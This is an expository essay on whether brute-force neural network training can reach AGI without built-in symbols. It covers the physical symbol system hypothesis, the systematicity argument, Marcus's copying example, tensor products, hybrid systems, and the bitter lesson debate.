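# Can large-scale neural network training produce artificial general intelligence without built-in symbols?

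## What do brute-force training, symbols and AGI mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks a human can. Definitions differ on exactly what counts, and since the 1950s researchers have also disagreed about how to build it. Some thought that intelligence consists of handling symbols according to rules, so engineers would have to work out both and program them in. Connectionists thought that it could arise from many simple connected units whose connections strengthen or weaken through learning. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, developed from the connectionist approach. The argument has continued despite their success, partly because people on both sides use "symbol" and "AGI" to mean several things.

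### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by links. Each link has a number attached, its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its link, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the units further on. What a network does with an input depends on its weights, and modern networks have millions, billions or trillions of them, according to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

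The weights start out random, and gradient descent, rather than a programmer, adjusts them a little at a time. For example, a unit with a single weight of 1 and an input of 2 outputs 2. If the right answer was 6, the squared error is 16, and calculus shows that a larger weight would reduce it. Raising the weight to 1.8 changes the output to 3.6 and lowers the squared error to 5.76. Training repeats this kind of correction over a vast number of examples, using an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate the right direction for every weight in the network at once.

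All modern LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how it handles text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and gives each piece an ID number. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the network has learned for it. Next, layers of "attention" mix information from the rest of the passage into each vector. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. Finally, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

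That last step is also the main training task. In next-token prediction, the network takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Because the correct answer is already in the text, developers can use trillions of tokens without labeling them by hand. Models trained only this way turned out to handle many tasks nobody had trained them for.

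Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes whole answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to make models more helpful and to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Brute-force training means improving a general-purpose network in these ways with huge amounts of computation and data, without programming in a theory of how thinking works. Engineers still choose the design, the data and the rewards, so the phrase somewhat understates their work. The scaling hypothesis is that enough computation and varied data will make such a network generally intelligent.

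### What a symbolic system does

In a symbolic system, a person writes down rules such as "if X is the parent of Y, and Y is the parent of Z, then X is the grandparent of Z." Suppose a program has this rule and two facts, that Ada is the parent of Ben and that Ben is the parent of Cleo. The program sets X to Ada and Y to Ben, looks for a fact in which Ben is the parent, sets Z to Cleo, and concludes that Ada is Cleo's grandparent. The rule works just as well the first time it is applied to names that are new to the program, such as Vork, Plim and Osta.

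It works because Ada and Vork are symbols. A symbol is a discrete unit that stands for something and combines with other symbols by rules that depend only on its form. Nothing in the program depends on who Ada is. These symbols are also built-in, because a designer put them and their rules into the system. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the predictable generalisation of older symbolic AI to its manually designed symbols and rules. But somebody has to think of every rule, and the grandparent program cannot use a family photograph until something else has turned it into facts.

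Setting X to Ada is an example of variable binding, which means attaching a particular item to a role so that one rule applies to any item. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) quotes a definition by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and colleagues, who describe it as tying together a variable, such as the X of algebra or the subject of a sentence, and an arbitrary instance of it. Because the instance is arbitrary, the single rule "X barks if X is a dog" covers every dog. Without binding, in an example from *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022), a system needs a separate rule for each dog, such as Rei or Bue.

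It is not obvious how a network could do this with vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the simplest scheme, which adds the vectors for the words in a sentence to get the vector for the sentence. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. But word order doesn't affect the sum, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get identical vectors. To tell who is chasing whom, a network must somehow mark which animal is the subject. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and they have raised it about brains too.

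Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. For example, someone who has never heard the phrase "purple walrus" can still understand it if they know both words and how adjectives work (the example comes from McCoy and colleagues). The grandparent program has this ability built in, within its tiny domain, whereas a neural network has to be tested for it.

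However, a system doesn't have to match the program's perfection to have human-level intelligence. Griffiths and colleagues note that people lose track of deeply nested sentences, and that their knowledge of the world can distort their judgement of whether an argument is logically valid. A network that occasionally makes such mistakes falls short of an ideal symbol system, as people do.

### What counts as AGI

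In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither gave a definition or a test. There is no generally accepted test for AGI.

An influential definition from ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, treats AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition gives little weight to stored knowledge and much more to how much experience a system needs before it can do something new. ARC Prize's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, therefore puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions and counts its actions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that in one setup Astra needed fewer actions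 than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

The phrase "as efficiently" is also ambiguous. Astra does better than people if we count only the moves inside a game, but worse if we count everything a learner took in beforehand. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, compared with trillions for an LLM. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach counts this earlier learning. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would still learn and reason better.

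Other definitions measure breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten equally weighted abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence testing, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and leaves out physical skills. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

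In a plain average, that zero lowers the total by ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a general intelligence should have no crippling gaps, and replaces the plain average with one that has an adjustable exponent, p. At p = 1 the result is the plain average, and lower values of p reduce it more when the scores are uneven. At p = 0.5, GPT-5's ten scores average about 49% instead of 57%. At p = 0, this type of average becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the total zero.

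Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig used a looser idea of breadth. They wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's account, this view separates generality from level of ability, so the first LLMs were general even though they were not very good, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman ability. People can therefore agree on what GPT-5 could do and still disagree on whether it was AGI. Depending on the definition, it was AGI when it was released, a little over halfway there, or disqualified by its memory.

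Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any scoring rule could settle whether a system is generally intelligent. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are very many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any formula that gives a precise score will have an equally plausible alternative that gives a very different one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

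These are fair complaints about the word "general", and a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a date for AGI. They matter less to the dispute about symbols. The classic objection to neural networks was that they could not do particular things that people do, such as apply a rule to an item they had never seen, and that objection can be true or false however AGI is defined. For this dispute, the range of human intellectual tasks, including learning new ones, is a good enough target, even though its boundary is vague. The objection also matters more under ARC Prize's definition than under a test of breadth, because a model with enormous stored knowledge can score well on breadth without encountering much that is new.

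### Three claims about doing without symbols

"AGI without symbols" can mean any of three things:

- (a) Designers need not build symbols in.
- (b) The trained network contains no symbols.
- (c) The finished system uses no symbolic tools.

Claim (a) is about what people put into the system before training, (b) is about what training leaves inside it, and (c) is about what runs alongside the network during use. Suppose a network learns addition purely from worked examples. Nobody programmed in the rule for carrying a digit, so (a) holds for addition. Training may still have produced an internal mechanism that carries digits, which would make (b) false. If the network passes long sums to a calculator, (c) is false as well.

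Real systems already show this combination. McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS, an OpenAI LLM designed without slots for "subject" or "object". They gave it a sentence about economists who stopped the polite tourists, then edited its internal vectors by subtracting their estimate of "polite, describing the object" and adding "polite, describing the subject". The model continued as though it had read about polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit, about 90% had the intended effect. This is strong evidence against (b), at least in its unqualified form, although a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time. McCoy and colleagues conclude that such networks are approximately symbolic.

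For (c), ARC Prize describes an experiment in which Astra could write and run its own code while it played. In a maze-like game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to solve the maze, another for combat and a third to model the moving patrols. These programs are fully symbolic tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Astra did not need them for the test as a whole, since it solved nearly all the games in a different setup that only preserved its earlier reasoning between moves.

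Tokens resemble built-in symbols in that they are discrete units supplied by designers, but they don't meet the definition. The token "appiness", for example, has no well-defined meaning, and no designer wrote rules for combining it with anything. Training data is a harder case. Griffiths and colleagues stress that LLMs learn from the products of symbolic systems: human language, computer code and mathematics. They add that attention resembles the memory look-up of symbolic computing, because information at one position can direct the network to another. Neither point refutes claim (a), since neither amounts to programming in the rules of thought, but these networks did develop in a world that contains symbols.

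Astra's notes are also an odd case. When it could carry forward only written notes, it invented an algebraic shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". These entries are symbols by any definition, but no separate program executed them, so they do not count against (c). Written symbols alone also do not show what is inside the network.

Much of the older debate was about (b). Eliminativists held that successful neural networks would let scientists explain the mind without symbols. Implementationalists replied that a network could behave like a symbol system only by containing one. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. This is also a claim about what an intelligent system must have, and it applies whether a programmer or a training run put the symbol system there. Finding variables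 inside a trained network would therefore refute (b) but, if anything, strengthen (a), since training would have produced what designers were supposed to have to supply.

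## Why might intelligence need built-in symbols?

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon had been writing AI programs since the 1950s, and their hypothesis was a generalisation from two decades of such work. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), a prize lecture published in 1976, describes a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are arrangements of symbols. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can designate an object, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in a way that depends on it. If an expression designates a process, the system can carry out that process. An ordinary computer running a program comes close to meeting this definition, as Newell and Simon intended.

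Newell and Simon claim that a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. By general intelligence they mean the range of intelligence seen in human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

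Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim that could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was that programs could solve puzzles, propose plans and play chess. The chess programs had gone from making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and then written symbolic programs that modelled what those people did. They added that nobody had a specific rival theory, since behaviourism and Gestalt psychology were too vague to run as programs. The evidence for necessity was weaker, because it came from one species and the lack of a rival in 1975 did not rule out a later one.

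Newell and Simon's hypothesis is most interesting as a claim about how a system organises the states that represent cats, dogs and chasing, whatever hardware it runs on. They thought an intelligent system itself works by manipulating symbols, which is a stronger claim than that a computer can run any computation. An intelligent LLM would therefore not confirm the hypothesis just by running on computers, which are physical symbol systems. The symbols at that level are binary digits encoding the network's weights, and none of them stands for a cat. If they counted, nothing could refute the hypothesis. Conversely, a 1980s VAX computer was physically a network of simple elements passing signals to one another, but it still processed symbols.

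### The argument from systematicity

The VAX example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who published the best-known argument for symbols in 1988, as connectionism was becoming fashionable. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
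2. Symbol structures explain this. If the thought that John loves the girl has parts for John, for loving and for the girl, then a mind that can form it already has what it needs to form the reverse.
3. A neural network either lacks representations with such parts, and leaves systematicity unexplained, or has them, and merely implements a symbol system.
4. So, at the level of thought, the mind is a symbol system.

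Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate what unsystematic thought would be like by comparing knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist could learn the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animals' thought to be systematic too. It would be very odd if someone could train an animal to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one where the triangle is larger. They have no survey of animal minds to cite, and say only that they are prepared to bet on it.

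The premise is hard to deny for simple swaps like these, but it is less secure for complicated combinations. Griffiths and colleagues report that people often use shortcuts that depart from the symbolic ideal, and that neural networks trained on many small practice tasks match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. Fodor and Pylyshyn would attribute many lapses to limited memory and attention, as they do people's trouble with deeply nested sentences. That may be right, but the behaviour to be explained is still only a strong tendency, and a theory that predicted flawless systematicity would itself need additions to account for the lapses.

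Symbols guarantee systematicity when combined with a preference for simple rules, but not on their own. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) defend the argument that symbols explain systematicity, but point out that symbol systems are systematic only "by default". For example, someone could write a grammar that allows "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but no sentence in which anyone other than Ann introduces people. Its rules would be longer and would need some special justification, but they would still be symbolic.

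Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that connectionists can't just stipulate that all networks in brains are systematic, and must explain what makes them so. Defenders of symbols have a similar but smaller problem, since they must explain why minds end up with the simple grammar.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also distinguish systematic behaviour from an explanation of it. A tiny language with two names, a and b, and one relation, R, has four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system could behave perfectly by storing all four as a list. But a list need not be complete, so if every mind that spoke this language had all four sentences, that would be a coincidence if they only stored lists. Analysing the sentences into names and a relation would explain it.

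A cognitive scientist needs that explanation, while an engineer could be satisfied with the behaviour. But even an engineer can't rely on a list of sentences for long, because 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs can make a billion noun-verb-noun sentences. A system that handles nearly all of them after seeing a small fraction must be reusing what it knows about the individual words.

Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a network with one unit labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A". When the first becomes active it activates the second, so the network infers A from "A and B". The labels are only for the reader, and the unit labelled "A and B" does not contain anything that means A. A symbolic machine could have a single rule to write P whenever it finds "P and Q", for any P and Q. In the network, the unit for "A and B and C" would need its own link to A, and a network could easily have that link but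 lack the one from "A and B". Fodor and Pylyshyn think such gaps would be everywhere if minds were networks, and they don't find them in people.

This is a good objection to networks that use one unit per statement. They extend it to networks that spread each representation over many units, because a spread-out representation need not have meaningful parts. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists had already tried many times to represent structure in networks, so the two sides could not really be disagreeing about structure. If any of those attempts worked, the argument would rest entirely on the charge of "mere implementation".

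Like Newell and Simon's hypothesis, Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is about what a finished mind contains, however the symbols got there. They say in a footnote that their kind of architecture is neutral on whether knowledge is innate or learned. They also allow the rules to be implicit in the machinery, as long as the data those rules work on have explicit structure. Even if sound, their argument would therefore count only against claim (b), that the trained network contains no symbols.

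### Marcus's copying example

Gary Marcus's argument is more relevant to design because it concerns what training fails to produce. His paper *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) gives a version of an example he first published in 1998. A network is trained to copy the binary numbers 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. People shown these examples quickly notice that the output equals the input, so they copy 1111 as 1111. A multilayer perceptron, the basic kind of network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, typically outputs 1110.

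In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus describes training networks to copy even numbers such as 2, 4, 8 and 12, which all end in 0 in binary. The networks then copied some other even numbers correctly, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example. Changing the settings made no difference, and neither did first training the network on odd numbers in another context. Marcus concluded that these networks can fill in gaps among the examples they have seen but can't extend a rule beyond them.

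The failure follows from how gradient descent works. In the simplest version of the network, each input digit has a direct link to each output digit. Suppose the link from the last input digit to the last output digit starts with a weight of 0.1. Each correction to a weight is proportional to the input on its link, and the last input digit is always 0 in training, so the weight stays at 0.1 however long training goes on. Training also adjusts the other links into the last output digit to produce 0, because that is always the right answer. When the input is 1111, the last output digit gets 0.1 from the last input digit and almost nothing from the others, so it rounds to 0.

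A program that follows the rule "output = input" avoids this problem because the rule contains a variable, which the program can bind to any number, odd or even.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran the experiment with all the five-digit binary numbers, training on the 16 even ones and testing on the 16 odd ones. Over 100 runs from random starting weights, a standard network copied 100% of the even numbers and 12% of the odd ones. Presumably it copied a few odd numbers correctly when a weight that never changed during training happened to start out large enough.

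The problem extends beyond binary digits to ordinary numbers. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes networks that learned to copy numbers between −5 and 5. When the researchers tested them on numbers from −20 to 20, the errors grew steeply outside the training range.

Most people who are told that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones will immediately accept YY and reject YZ. In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) proved that training can't teach this preference to a network with a separate input unit for each letter. Swapping Y and Z wherever either is the second letter of a word turns YY into YZ but leaves the training words unchanged, because they contain neither letter. Training also gives the network no basis for treating the Y and Z units differently, because neither is ever active. Any difference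 in the network's ratings of YY and YZ therefore comes from its random starting weights.

#### What the example assumes

Both results depend on how the designer sets up the network. Marcus's network has a separate input for each digit, and each input has its own weights, so nothing it learns about one digit carries over to another. Nothing in its setup indicates that the fourth output digit corresponds to the fourth input digit, which people can see on the page.

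Mitchell and Bowers suggest using different arbitrary symbols at each position and shuffling their order in the output, so that "!h\*7@" might become "8j?:y". A person would then find it much harder to know what to do with a symbol they hadn't seen before, which is closer to the problem the network faces.

Changing the set-up can remove the failure completely. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, tried four changes, and all four gave almost perfect copying of odd numbers:

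- They swapped the codes, so that the network received 0 for the digit 1 and 1 for the digit 0. The last input was then always active during training. They call this a cheap hack, because it works only for this particular problem.
- They required the matrix of weights to be orthogonal, which roughly means that it has to preserve everything in the input. This too works only when a single digit stays fixed during training.
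- They turned the digits into a single number before the network saw them. A network with one input and a straight-line function extends to numbers of any size, although this avoids the original difficulty more than it solves it.
- They used a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position. What it learns about copying the first few digits then applies to the last one automatically.

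The convolutional network, a design almost twenty years older than Marcus's challenge, is the most informative case. It scored 100% on the odd numbers in Mitchell and Bowers's experiment. It had to learn the rule "output = input" from the examples, but its designers had decided that all positions should share their weights, which is a large part of why the rule works.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues found that how the letters are encoded also matters. With one unit per letter, their networks showed no sign of rating YY higher than YZ. When each letter instead activated three of 26 units, so that different letters could share units, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though the separation was far from perfect.

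The example shows that a network needs some built-in assumption about which cases are alike, but the assumption doesn't have to be a symbol or a rule. This is partly compatible with Marcus's own theory. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), the negative result in his 2001 book is about networks that spread one variable over many units, as the binary digits do.

It is unclear how often real training data have a gap like the missing final 1. An LLM has certainly seen odd numbers, but Marcus thinks comparable gaps are common in open-ended domains, and critics continue to find tasks on which larger models fail.

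### Smolensky's tensor products

The best-known reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who showed how vectors could have the kind of structure they had asked for. His method separates a structure into roles, such as subject and object, and fillers, such as "cats" and "dogs". *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) notes that computer scientists would call the roles variables and the fillers values. Each role and filler has its own vector, and an operation called the tensor product binds a filler to its role.

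A small example shows how this works. Let the fillers be:

- cats = [1, 2]
- dogs = [3, 1]

and the roles be:

- subject = [1, 1]
- object = [1, −1]

The tensor product multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. For "cats" as subject, the top row is 1 × [1, 1] and the bottom row is 2 × [1, 1], which gives rows [1, 1] and [2, 2]. For "dogs" as object, the rows are 3 × [1, −1] and 1 × [1, −1], or [3, −3] and [1, −1]. Adding the two grids entry by entry gives the representation of "cats chase dogs". (The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out.)

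| Sentence | Plain addition of fillers | Sum of tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | [4, 3] | rows [4, −2] and [3, 1] |
| dogs chase cats | [4, 3] | rows [4, 2] and [3, −1] |

Plain addition runs into the binding problem again, but the tensor products avoid it. The left-hand column of each grid, 4 and 3, is the plain sum of the two animals' vectors. The right-hand column is the subject's vector minus the object's, so it changes sign when the animals trade places.

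To find out who is chasing, the network multiplies the grid by the subject vector. For "cats chase dogs", the top row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2 and the bottom row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. The subject vector multiplied by itself is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and dividing by that gives [1, 2], the vector for "cats". Multiplying the grid by the object vector gives [6, 2], and dividing by 2 gives [3, 1], the vector for "dogs". The two fillers don't interfere because the role vectors are at right angles. Multiplying one role vector by the other gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the other animal adds nothing to the result.

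Right angles make the arithmetic easy, but they are not essential. McCoy and colleagues note that this procedure, called unbinding, is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. (When they are not at right angles, unbinding uses a slightly different vector to read each role.) At most two vectors of two numbers can be independent, so adding the verb would require role vectors with at least three numbers.

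Tensor products answer the complaint about gaps. The same operation binds "cats", "dogs" or any new filler that has a vector to the subject role, so a system that can represent "cats chase dogs" in this way must also be able to represent "dogs chase cats". Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised an earlier proposal that used separate, unanalysed features for "John as the one who acts" and "John as the one acted on", because nothing connected the two. In a tensor product, both are built from the same vector for John.

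They had also insisted that mental processes must respond to structure, and networks can do that with tensor products too. Reversing the signs in the right-hand column of the grid turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats". The same step swaps subject and object whatever the fillers are, so it works like a symbolic rule that depends only on form. The step is a linear transformation, so a single layer of ordinary weights can perform it. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) says that one purpose of the design is to let a network operate on a whole structure at once while still being able to extract individual fillers.

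Tensor products grow with each level of nesting. A filler can itself be a structure, as "cats chase dogs" is in "Ann thinks that cats chase dogs". Binding a four-number grid to another two-number role takes eight numbers, and each further level doubles the total. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* reports that Marcus considered tensor products a partial answer with specific weaknesses and proposed a different scheme.

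### Is this only an implementation?

Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer any success of this kind by arguing that a network with structured representations, and processes that respond to that structure, is a symbol system running on unusual hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: a connectionist theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the symbolic theory. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains that, on this view, the network's internal states would belong to neurology and be irrelevant to psychology.

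Smolensky rejected that conclusion but accepted much of the challenge. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols, but that getting it from a network takes considerable ingenuity.

Whether tensor products are "merely" an implementation depends partly on what counts as a part of a representation. Fodor and Pylyshyn require a complex representation to literally contain its constituents, as the written expression "A and B" contains an A. In the example above, the number 4 is the sum of a 1 from "cats" and a 3 from "dogs", and no entry or group of entries belongs to "cats" alone. Yet a network can recover "cats" exactly and use it in rule-like operations. It seems fair to call this a symbol structure in an unfamiliar form, unless someone can explain what else a symbol structure has to do.

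The charge matters in psychology, where the dispute was over which theory describes the mind. It matters much less to someone trying to build AGI, who can accept a network that implements symbols. The weak point for AGI is that Smolensky worked out the roles, fillers and binding operation by hand, so tensor products prove that a network can hold symbolic structure but not that training will produce it. McCoy and colleagues have since found close approximations to tensor products inside language models that nobody designed to have them.

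### Combining symbols with networks, or learning them

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that advocates of symbolic programs and of neural networks were both looking for a single neat principle that didn't exist. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) says that symbolic programs were too rigid to handle exceptions and approximations. They could help a robot assemble machinery in a factory, where conditions are controlled, but not do housework. Neural networks were good at recognising patterns and retrieving knowledge, but bad at parsing sentences, pursuing goals and keeping track of several things at once. He blamed these weaknesses on too little structure and poor short-term memory.

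Minsky wanted systems that use several kinds of representation, with managers that switch to another kind when one isn't working. For example, the sentence "Mary gave Jack the book" might call up a picture of the scene, a feeling of handing something over, a script of what usually happens when people give things, and some guesses about Mary's motives. No single format is good for all of these. Minsky thought the brain also works this way, having evolved many specialised parts, and that AI researchers should take biology as their model instead of physics.

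Minsky's description of networks is out of date, since LLMs can parse sentences and write working programs, but his point about structure has lasted better. Connectionists hoped to build learning systems with as little structure as possible, but he pointed out that even an architecture that looks neutral contains an assumption about which things are similar. The copying example shows this, since a standard network treats the last digit as unrelated to the others and a convolutional network treats all the digits alike. His case for variety is also reasonable, but it leaves open whether engineers have to build in the symbolic parts or a large network could develop them.

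In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols but deny that anyone has to hard-code the ability. They favour the view that symbols are mostly cultural inventions, like maps and rituals, which our ancestors developed to coordinate their activities. On this view, people first learn to use symbols in public, and silent reasoning in words or numbers comes from that practice. Marcus holds roughly the reverse view, that the capacity to manipulate symbols is innate and that language and arithmetic depend on it.

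The two views imply different explanations of the same mistake. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes produced a pink beagle, or put the harness on the squirrel. This is a failure of variable binding, meaning that the right properties are attached to the wrong things. According to Browning and LeCun, Marcus treats symbolic reasoning as all or nothing, so for him such errors show that the system has none. If the ability comes in degrees, the errors could just as well come from a system that is still learning. A few bad pictures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Better evidence would be whether the errors become rare with further training, and whether that improvement extends to unfamiliar combinations.

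Browning and LeCun also have a practical objection to adding a symbolic module. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the result, and a module that manipulates discrete symbols doesn't provide the smooth gradient this requires. They worry that routing all reasoning through such a module would create a bottleneck and lose the unexpected solutions that networks find. Still, they tell researchers to use hybrids wherever they work, while noting that forty years of attempts have not produced a complete solution. They do not endorse the scaling hypothesis either, saying that scaling up alone will not produce human-like intelligence.

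Experiments with infants challenge the idea that symbols come from culture. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds three-syllable strings with a single pattern, such as "ga ti ga", followed by strings of new syllables. The infants showed more interest when the new strings broke the pattern, as "wo fe fe" does. Marcus adds that later work suggests even newborns can do something similar, before they have had time to pick up their culture's symbolic habits. But infants may not need symbols to recognise these patterns. Mitchell and Bowers designed a network with shared weights that can recognise the same patterns in words it has never encountered. Evolution may have given infants a similar bias, much as engineers build one into a convolutional network, and symbols may come later.

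## Why might large-scale training be enough?

The case for large-scale training rests on the history of AI research rather than on what thinking seems to require, which is where arguments for built-in symbols start. In that history, systems given a lot of human knowledge have repeatedly lost to simpler systems that used more computation.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, named this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and explained it by the falling price of computation. The available computing power barely changes during a typical research project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in more human knowledge of the problem. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

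His first two cases are chess and Go. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and they complained that brute-force search was not how people play. Something similar happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, but that work became irrelevant once programs searched on a large scale. Self-play, in which a program learns to estimate who is winning by playing against itself, also helped.

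In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems that did much more calculation. Deep learning later did better with even less built-in knowledge. Early computer vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or other features that researchers had designed by hand. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced those programs.

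Sutton concludes that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. He therefore advises researchers to build in only general methods for discovery. He considers the contents of minds endlessly complex, and thinks designers should leave the system to find things like space, objects and symmetries itself. This goes further than claim (a), that designers need not build symbols in, because Sutton thinks building them in gets in the way.

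Four cases chosen by the person making the argument can't establish a law, and one of them, chess, wasn't a victory for neural networks. Deep Blue was a symbolic program that represented the pieces explicitly and applied the rules of chess to them. Newell and Simon had counted earlier chess programs as evidence for their hypothesis. Deep Blue's engineers also built much chess knowledge into its method of scoring positions. So chess is evidence for relying on search more than on hand-coded expertise, but it's little evidence on whether AI needs symbols.

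The other cases are better evidence for learning, although success was easy to measure in each of them. When nobody can tell whether a system did well, it is less clear what to scale up. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods plus computation keep winning, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply.

### Brooks's reply

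The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved to other parts of the work. People had designed convolutional networks, the great success of image recognition, to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would require many times more computation in training.

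Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. Engineers could teach a network the same thing with enough labelled pictures, but Brooks counts that as building in knowledge too, because people would put the knowledge into the labels. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and design special chips to run the trained network.

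Brooks is right that the human work didn't disappear. Sutton half concedes this when he says that modern vision systems use "only" convolution and certain invariances, because people built in those assumptions. Convolution's shared weights also solved Marcus's copying problem. But sharing weights across positions gives the network no information about stop signs. That one design decision can serve for every object in every picture, whereas the older vision programs needed people to work out which features mattered.

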